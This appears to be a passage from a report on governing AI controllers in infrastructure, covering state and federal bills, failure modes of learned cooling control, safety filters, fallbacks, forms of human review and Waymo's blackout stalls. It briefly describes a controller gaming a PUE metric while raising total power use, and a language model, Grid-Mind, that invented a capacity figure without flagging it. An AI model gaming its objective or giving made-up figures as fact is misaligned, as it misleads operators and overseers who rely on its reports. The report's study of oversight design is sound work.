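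### Bills in other states and in Congress

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* is closer to Montana's final law than to Montana's first draft. It is somewhat stricter than the final law because it requires a policy that "conforms" to a framework, which is easier to check than a policy whose author only had to consider one. A House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. A right-to-compute bill in New Hampshire did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). South Carolina legislators introduced a bill in January that appears to follow Montana's law.

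On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to manage risks, undergo audits and report incidents, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law could make the model inside an agent safer, but it applies primarily to developers, so it generally wouldn't cover a utility that gave the agent too much access.

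The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would let DHS order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Montana's original bill would have put operators, not the government, in control of shutdown. A DHS order against a widely used model could disable agents at many utilities on the same day, including some that were working well, and operators would then need the fallback that Montana no longer requires.

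The federal government could also restrict state AI laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* covers a bipartisan draft from 2026 that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Duties on infrastructure operators, like those in Montana and Ohio, concern the use of AI, so the bill probably wouldn't block them. It seems more likely to block Illinois's law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

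### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model laws for states, supports Trump's policy. It warned that broad licensing or compliance duties based on levels of risk could keep new companies out and slow software development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). The Mackinac Center likewise wants regulation only where necessary to protect the public.

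The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for voluntary standards on different grounds. Its *AI for the Grid* cites a survey in which only 23 per cent of grid operators used AI in daily operations such as forecasting demand. CSIS attributes slow adoption partly to the lack of agreed ways to check that the tools work. It wants NIST to work with FERC, the Department of Energy and industry to adapt its voluntary framework to particular grid tasks. The department and the states could then use these standards when awarding grants and loans, giving companies a reason to follow them without a legal duty.

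Sector-specific advice can be tailored to different tasks, and agencies can publish it quickly. Requiring a person to approve each action might suit an outage request but would be impossible for a controller that must act within ten seconds. CISA and its partners issued their agent guidance five months after the operational technology principles, while NERC took 27 months after the Virginia load loss of July 2024 to adopt its first standards for computing loads.

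The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act support binding rules, as does the Illinois legislature for model developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) contrasts DHS's voluntary framework with the European Union's AI Act, which places binding duties on AI in critical infrastructure.

The best argument for binding rules is that an operator doesn't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose an AI controller saves its operator $1 million a year but adds a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a failure that would cost the operator $20 million and everyone else $200 million. The operator's expected loss from failures is $200,000 a year, so it comes out $800,000 ahead. But the expected loss to everyone, including the operator, is $2.2 million a year, which is more than the controller saves. Advice that relies on the operator's self-interest won't prevent this, but a binding duty or full liability might.

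NERC's experience with data centres somewhat supports this argument, since most grid companies lacked adequate procedures before NERC moved to binding standards. The 3,800 MW loss in July 2026 is weaker evidence that voluntary measures failed, because companies had had less than three months to carry out NERC's "essential actions".

Voluntary advice can also gain legal force without a new law. A customer can write it into a contract, and someone suing after an accident can use it to argue that the operator was careless. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects users of agents to face growing compliance demands, and advises companies to keep records of how they reduced the risks.

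The two sides are closer on infrastructure than on AI in general. ALEC's model *Right to Compute Act* says the government has a compelling interest in requiring operators of AI-controlled infrastructure to write a risk policy. In testimony on Ohio's bill, the Mackinac Center called such policies "prudent safeguards". Both groups accept this requirement, but the first draft of Montana's bill would also have made operators show every year that they could run the facility without the AI.

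That requirement would make a better binding rule than per-step review or a list of approved methods. It applies to a chiller, a pump or a cloud agent, and each sector can work out its own test. It would be most expensive where AI replaced people rather than older automation. A US plant with a column like the one at ENEOS Materials would have to keep enough trained operators to run it by hand, day and night, losing some of the labour savings that made the AI attractive.

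## How control without per-step review fails, and what can limit the harm

A learned cooling controller that chooses new settings every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If an engineer needs three minutes to check each one, review takes 14.4 hours per site per day, almost two shifts. A company with 100 such sites would need 60 reviewers on duty at all times, who could easily cost more than the electricity saved. Each setting would also take effect three minutes late, just two minutes before the controller chose the next one.

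The owner could shorten the checks or make fewer decisions. At ten seconds each, 288 checks take 48 minutes, but in ten seconds an engineer can do little more than confirm that the numbers look familiar. Hourly decisions would need 72 minutes of proper review a day. They might keep much of the saving in a large building, where temperatures change slowly, but would be useless for an AI cluster whose power use jumps within seconds.

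Even 14.4 hours of review may provide less checking than it seems to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

Requests for review can also arrive all at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic signals. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

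Waymo cars stopped 1,593 times in the affected area, according to Waymo data reported by The Voice of San Francisco. Just over 800 cars entered the area, so some stopped more than once. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transport authority (SFCTA), reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The phone line for emergency services was overloaded, and one city employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

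In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people can handle 140 requests a minute. At 100 requests a minute, few cars wait long. If 200 a minute arrive for ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting at the end, and the last car waits more than four minutes. A staff large enough for an average day can therefore be far too small when one power cut causes hundreds of cars to request help at once.

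Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars don't need to request confirmation at each dark signal. One human decision then replaces hundreds, but every car acts on it even if it is wrong.

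A quick answer can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped correctly for a school bus, then asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car would have been safer if it had not asked, though nobody was hurt.

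Without review of each step, a controller can fail in five main ways. Its objective may be incomplete, its model may drift, or its own choices may narrow the data it learns from. The operators may lose the practice they need to take over, or the controller may depend on the equipment it controls.

### An incomplete objective

Data-centre owners often judge efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy divided by the energy delivered to the computing equipment. A lower PUE looks more efficient, but a controller can lower it while the site uses more electricity.

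This happens because both the hall and the servers have fans. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. Slowing the hall's fans by 10 per cent therefore cuts their power by 27 per cent. The servers' fans may then speed up to compensate, and PUE counts their electricity as computing. In the example below, the hall's fans are the only cooling equipment, and the servers' fans use an extra 40 kilowatts (kW).

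| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment, including server fans | 1,000 kW | 1,040 kW |
| Hall fans | 100 kW | 73 kW |
| Total | 1,100 kW | 1,113 kW |
| PUE | 1.10 | 1.07 |

A controller rewarded for a lower PUE would keep slowing the hall's fans even as the electricity bill rose. Reviewing each step would not help if the reviewer also judged the steps by PUE.

The opposite mistake is to reject a good action because one machine uses more power. In the simulated data centre that Zhang and colleagues built with Alibaba, the best controller set the water colder than the alternatives did. The chillers used more electricity, but the pumps moved less water, and the whole cooling system used less electricity. Judging the controller on the chillers alone would have missed this saving. Measuring the whole site's electricity avoids both mistakes, though it still leaves out water use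 and wear.

### Drift that good control hides

A controller that compensates well for a developing fault also makes the fault harder to see. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is beyond control.

Suppose dirt slowly builds up in a heat exchanger. To keep the hall at 25°C, the controller opens a water valve by a further two percentage points each week, starting from 60 per cent open. The temperature holds for 20 weeks. Then the valve is fully open, and the hall begins to warm. Staff who watched only the temperature would have no warning, but a chart of the valve's position would have shown a clear trend within a month or two.

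Retraining can hide the fault even more. A model trained when the exchanger was clean will predict more cooling than the valve now delivers, and the growing error is a useful warning. If engineers keep updating the model with new data, its predictions adjust to the dirty exchanger and the error disappears. They can preserve the warning by comparing the measurements with predictions from a frozen copy of the original model.

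### Learning from its own choices

A controller can learn only from the results of actions that have been tried, and once it runs the plant, it chooses which actions to try.

Suppose setting A uses 100 kW and setting B uses 95 kW, but the model wrongly predicts 105 kW for B. The controller always chooses A, so it never collects the data that would correct the prediction. If the model had wrongly predicted 90 kW for B, the controller would have chosen B and collected data showing the error. So the errors that last are mostly those that make a good action look bad.

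This wastes a little electricity in normal weather, but it can matter more in unusual conditions. If the controller has kept the supply air between 22 and 24°C for a year and engineers retrain it only on that year's data, the model has no examples of 18°C air, so its predictions are unreliable in a heatwave that calls for 18°C.

Zhang and colleagues describe a method that treats any action whose effects are poorly known as if it led to a shutdown with a penalty. This stops a controller from choosing an action merely because the model is wrong about it, but it also keeps the controller within familiar conditions, so the gap in the data remains. Experiments like those BCOOLER ran on working chillers fill the gap but carry some risk. Keeping older data from different conditions is safer, where they exist.

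Human approvals can create a similar loop for language-model agents. Developers commonly train these models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that this training could reinforce the effects of poor oversight. If tired reviewers approve almost everything, the agent learns little from their approvals about which actions were safe.

### Operators who no longer practise

If an AI runs a plant 98 per cent of the time and five crews share the rest, each crew operates it by hand for about 35 hours a year, down from about 1,750 before the AI. The hours left to the crews are also likely to include the most difficult ones.

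Bainbridge explained why this is dangerous. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. Unused skills fade, so an expert who has only watched for years may control the plant like a beginner. When the process swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or the last adjustment was too large. People also usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

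Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge reported that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called to a sudden failure doesn't have that time. Even a motivated person can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, so watching the screens continuously doesn't solve the problem. Making operators write down readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

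The first operators of an automated plant may still remember how to run it by hand, but their successors may never have learned. At one plant Bainbridge knew, operators switched the process to manual on night shifts when no managers were present, perhaps partly to keep their skills.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research on how airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills erode and a study of the risk of skill loss among endoscopists who had used AI. These jobs differ from running a refinery, so the research doesn't show how quickly a control-room operator would lose skill.

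Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that was impractical, practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training for those has to teach general ways of solving problems. People overseeing a more reliable AI need more of this training because they take over less often.

### A controller in the hall it cools

Circular dependence means a controller needs the service it controls. Suppose a cooling controller runs on servers in the hall it cools. The hall is at 25°C, and without cooling it warms by 1°C a minute.

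| Minute | Hall temperature | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25°C | A brief power fault stops all the chillers, while batteries keep the servers running |
| 2 | 27°C | The controller orders the chillers to restart, which takes 16 minutes |
| 15 | 40°C | A network switch overheats and shuts down, cutting the controller off from the chillers |
| 18 | 43°C | The chillers are ready but need a command to open their water valves, which the controller can't send |
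| 20 | 45°C | The servers shut down, including those that run the controller and the operators' screens |

The controller was working correctly, but it lost its connection three minutes before it could restore the cooling. If its servers can't restart until the hall is cooler, the controller can't restore the cooling itself, and somebody has to open the valves by hand.

A second copy of the controller in the same hall would fail with the first. A copy in another building would survive the heat but might still need the failed switch to reach the chillers. A simple local rule is safer, under which the chillers finish restarting and open the valves themselves if they receive no message from the AI for one minute. Engineers can test this by disconnecting the AI on a cool day.

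Parts of this sequence have happened in real data centres, though AI was not a reported cause. Data Center Dynamics reports that at an AWS site in Frankfurt, air handlers failed, servers began to switch off, and then several redundant network switches shut down. Staff could normally have restored the cooling in time, but a fire suppression system had activated and kept them out.

Spare chillers can take over when one chiller breaks, but they don't help if the system that controls them all fails. In August 2019, one control system failure disabled several redundant cooling systems at an AWS site in Tokyo, according to the company's status message, reproduced in Elastic's *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1*. The chillers came back almost three hours after servers began to overheat.

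An incident at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State ended better. On 21 January 2026, all three chillers in one building shut down, and the backup could replace only one of them. The laboratory's *Time Meeting 01-27-2026* (2026) reports that several racks of computing servers overheated and shut down, while the storage, network and infrastructure racks kept running. A controller on the infrastructure racks would have kept running too. Half an hour after the first servers failed, gas alarms forced everyone out of the building for two hours, so a plan that relied on someone opening a valve by hand might not have worked.

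Operators also need to see what is happening when the main system is down. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* (2026) stresses the importance of monitoring a service independently of the systems that control it. In the example, a thermometer and a telephone line that don't rely on the hall's network would be a good start.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each action before it reaches the equipment and changes any that would bring the plant too close to a limit too quickly. Let *h* be the distance to the limit. The filter allows an action only if

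*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(now)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the remaining distance that one step may use. Engineers call *h* a control barrier function.

If the limit is 27°C, the current reading is 25°C and γ is 0.5, at least half of the 2°C distance must remain after the next step, so the next reading may reach 26°C. The two after that may reach 26.5°C and 26.75°C. The readings can approach the limit but never pass it. A smaller γ makes the approach slower, while a γ of 1 would let the controller go to the limit in one step.

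The filter uses a model to predict the next temperature reading. If the controller sets the fan speed to 60 per cent, the model might predict 26.4°C, which is above the 26°C limit. If each extra percentage point of speed lowers the prediction by 0.05°C, the filter raises the speed to 68 per cent, the lowest speed that meets the limit. Zhang and colleagues replace unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones in this way. They note that the replacement may perform worse than the original, so they also test controllers in simulation beforehand.

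The calculation depends on an accurate sensor reading. If the sensor reads 1.5°C low, the true temperature is 27.5°C when the reading is 26°C, which breaks the limit even though the filter has followed its rule exactly.

Engineers can allow for this by subtracting the largest plausible sensor error from the distance. At a reading of 25°C, *h* is then 27 − 25 − 1.5, or 0.5°C. The next reading may rise only to 25.25°C, at which the true temperature is at most 26.75°C. This keeps the hall safe, but when the sensor is accurate, the hall is cooler than necessary, which uses extra electricity. A second sensor may cost less than that electricity. The filter needs a similar allowance for errors in its predictions.

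Sometimes no action satisfies the filter's condition. If the chillers have stopped and the fans are already at full speed, no better action is available. The filter also enforces only the limits engineers set, so a temperature filter won't prevent the servers' fans from using more electricity.

Language-model agents are harder to filter because there is often no meaningful *h*. For example, no number measures how far a command to delete a server is from a limit. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to apply control theory to these models, including ways to steer their output away from unwanted meanings. However, permissions still give a firmer limit for an agent that issues commands.

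### When a fallback should take over

The system needs a fallback controller for when the filter runs out of safe actions or the AI stops working. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a safety standard, ISO 21448, that emphasises defining the conditions a system can handle, detecting when it has left them and triggering a safe fallback. For a cooling controller, the trigger could be a missing message, conflicting readings from two sensors, or predictions that have been wrong for several cycles.

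The fallback has to start before the hall reaches its temperature limit. If a fault warms the hall by 0.2°C a minute and the fallback takes five minutes to have any effect, the hall will warm by another 1°C in that time. To keep the hall at or below a limit of 27°C, the fallback must therefore take over by the time the hall reaches 26°C.

Engineers also have to decide what the fallback should do. Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised. For failures that develop within seconds, she argued for a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she said nobody should build the process.

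A fallback that is safe for one machine can be dangerous when many machines use it at once. A single Waymo car that stops and waits for help usually causes little trouble, but hundreds stopping in one district can block a fire engine. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the stalled cars were blocking one another. Clearing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car separately. Designers therefore have to test what happens when the whole fleet falls back at once, as grid planners need to know what happens when many data centres switch to backup power together.

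### Four forms of review

People can review a system's limits, exceptions or outcomes instead of each step. The table compares four options for the cooling controller. The times for limits and outcomes are rough guesses. The time for exceptions is based on the assumption that the system flags 2 per cent of its decisions and that each flagged decision takes ten minutes to examine.

| What people review | What they judge | Time per site | Main weakness |
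|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | Every new setting | 14.4 hours a day | Fatigue and delay |
| Limits | The objective, operating envelope and fallback, before use and after each change | A day or two a month | Dangers nobody thought of |
| Exceptions | Decisions the system flags as unusual or uncertain | About an hour a day | Errors the system doesn't flag, and many flags at once |
| Outcomes | Energy use, temperatures, alarms and wear over a period | An hour or two a week | The harm has already happened |

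Per-step review is a poor check on an optimiser even when there is time for it. If a controller weighs thousands of readings and sets the chilled water to 7.3°C, an engineer has little basis for saying that 7.1°C would have been better. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that when a computer works faster than people and considers more factors than they can, they can't check in real time that it is applying its rules correctly, and can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable.

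Human approval works better for actions that are rare, easy to understand and hard to undo, such as deleting a live server environment. A few such requests a week cause little fatigue.

For most learned controllers, reviewers' time is best spent on limits, because one good decision applies to every later step. Reviewing limits can also prevent circular dependence, which an engineer can find on a diagram before anything fails. Reviewing outcomes comes too late to protect anyone from contaminated water, but it is better for finding drift and incomplete objectives if reviewers look at measures the controller doesn't optimise.

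Waymo relied mostly on review of exceptions, which failed in the blackout because the exceptions arose at the same time. This kind of review also depends on the system flagging decisions that are uncertain. During Grid-Mind's development, for example, the language model invented a capacity figure and gave no indication that the figure might be wrong. Random checks of unflagged decisions can find such errors.

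Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Each day, a plant could randomly select five cycles and have an operator choose the settings before seeing the AI's choice. At three minutes per cycle, this would take 15 minutes a day and give the operator some practice. Planting failures to keep operators alert is riskier. Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting the system. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue.

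### Recent tests of safe learned control

Zhang and colleagues ran some of the most detailed tests on keeping a learned cooling controller within limits. After the system checks an action in simulation, an expert can approve it, change it or choose a more cautious controller. The best controllers never broke the limits, which were 18 to 27°C for the air entering the servers and 30 to 60 per cent for humidity.

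The perfect record is partly a result of selection. Before the final comparison, Zhang and colleagues discarded controllers that had broken the limits, then ran the rest in the same simulation. The simulation's predictions of the temperature of air leaving the servers were also off by an average of about 1 per cent, or 0.3°C at 30°C, which matters for a controller that runs close to a limit. Zhang and colleagues say the method still needs testing in a range of large, working data centres. Those tests should include faulty sensors and failed chillers, because a safety filter has little to do in normal operation.

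Wang and colleagues propose another approach, which is to build physical laws such as the conservation of energy into the model. A model bound by that law can't predict that the servers' heat has disappeared, even in conditions missing from its training data. But it can still be wrong about how fast a worn chiller will respond. Wang and colleagues report that only 19 per cent of people were confident about using machine learning in a real data centre, and attribute this to gaps in the data and the industry's aversion to risk.

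BCOOLER's live trials with Trane remain better evidence of safety in ordinary conditions, though at three months they were too short to show how often rare failures occur.

### Bounded automation or tired operators

Supporters of automation argue that a controller with firm limits is safer than a tired person, and the evidence on human attention supports them. An operator can't stay alert to rare faults through a twelve-hour night shift, whereas a float switch works equally well at any hour. Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the city. The comparison is Waymo's own, but if it is even roughly right, replacing the cars with human drivers because of one evening's problems would probably injure more people.

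Critics reply that average performance doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose 100 sites with human operators each have one serious failure every ten years, at different times. A repair crew can deal with these ten failures a year one by one. If the same AI runs all 100 sites and a shared fault disables them all once in a century, the average falls to one failure a year. But all 100 sites fail on the same day, when there may be only enough crews and spare chillers for two or three. The AI could therefore reduce failures tenfold on average and still cause a worse emergency than any before it. Owners can reduce this risk by updating a few sites at a time and giving sites different fallbacks.

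Bainbridge questioned whether automation removes human error. Designers make mistakes too, and they leave operators with whatever tasks they couldn't automate, which may be the hardest ones. Mitchell and colleagues accept that people often oversee AI badly, but conclude that developers should design agents around the needs of the people who oversee them. Their argument is strongest for language-model agents, because nobody can list in advance everything such an agent might do, and weaker for a controller that can only choose a water temperature between 6 and 10°C.

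For that kind of controller, the supporters have the better case if the limits cover the main dangers, separate equipment enforces them, and the fallback works without the AI. Tired people approving 288 settings a day would add little protection. Their case is much weaker where the system can meet situations its designers didn't foresee and stopping is dangerous.

In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a critic of robotaxis, says regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. Another critic, Missy Cummings of George Mason University, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff during a catastrophic failure. At San Francisco's hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars or when it would increase its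 capacity to respond.

Four months later, robotaxis stalled again, this time among more than 100,000 people leaving the Fourth of July fireworks. Some reportedly ran out of battery, and tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of them, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The traffic signals were working, so Waymo's new messages about power cuts would not have helped. The mayor has asked California to make companies show through testing that their cars can handle large public events.
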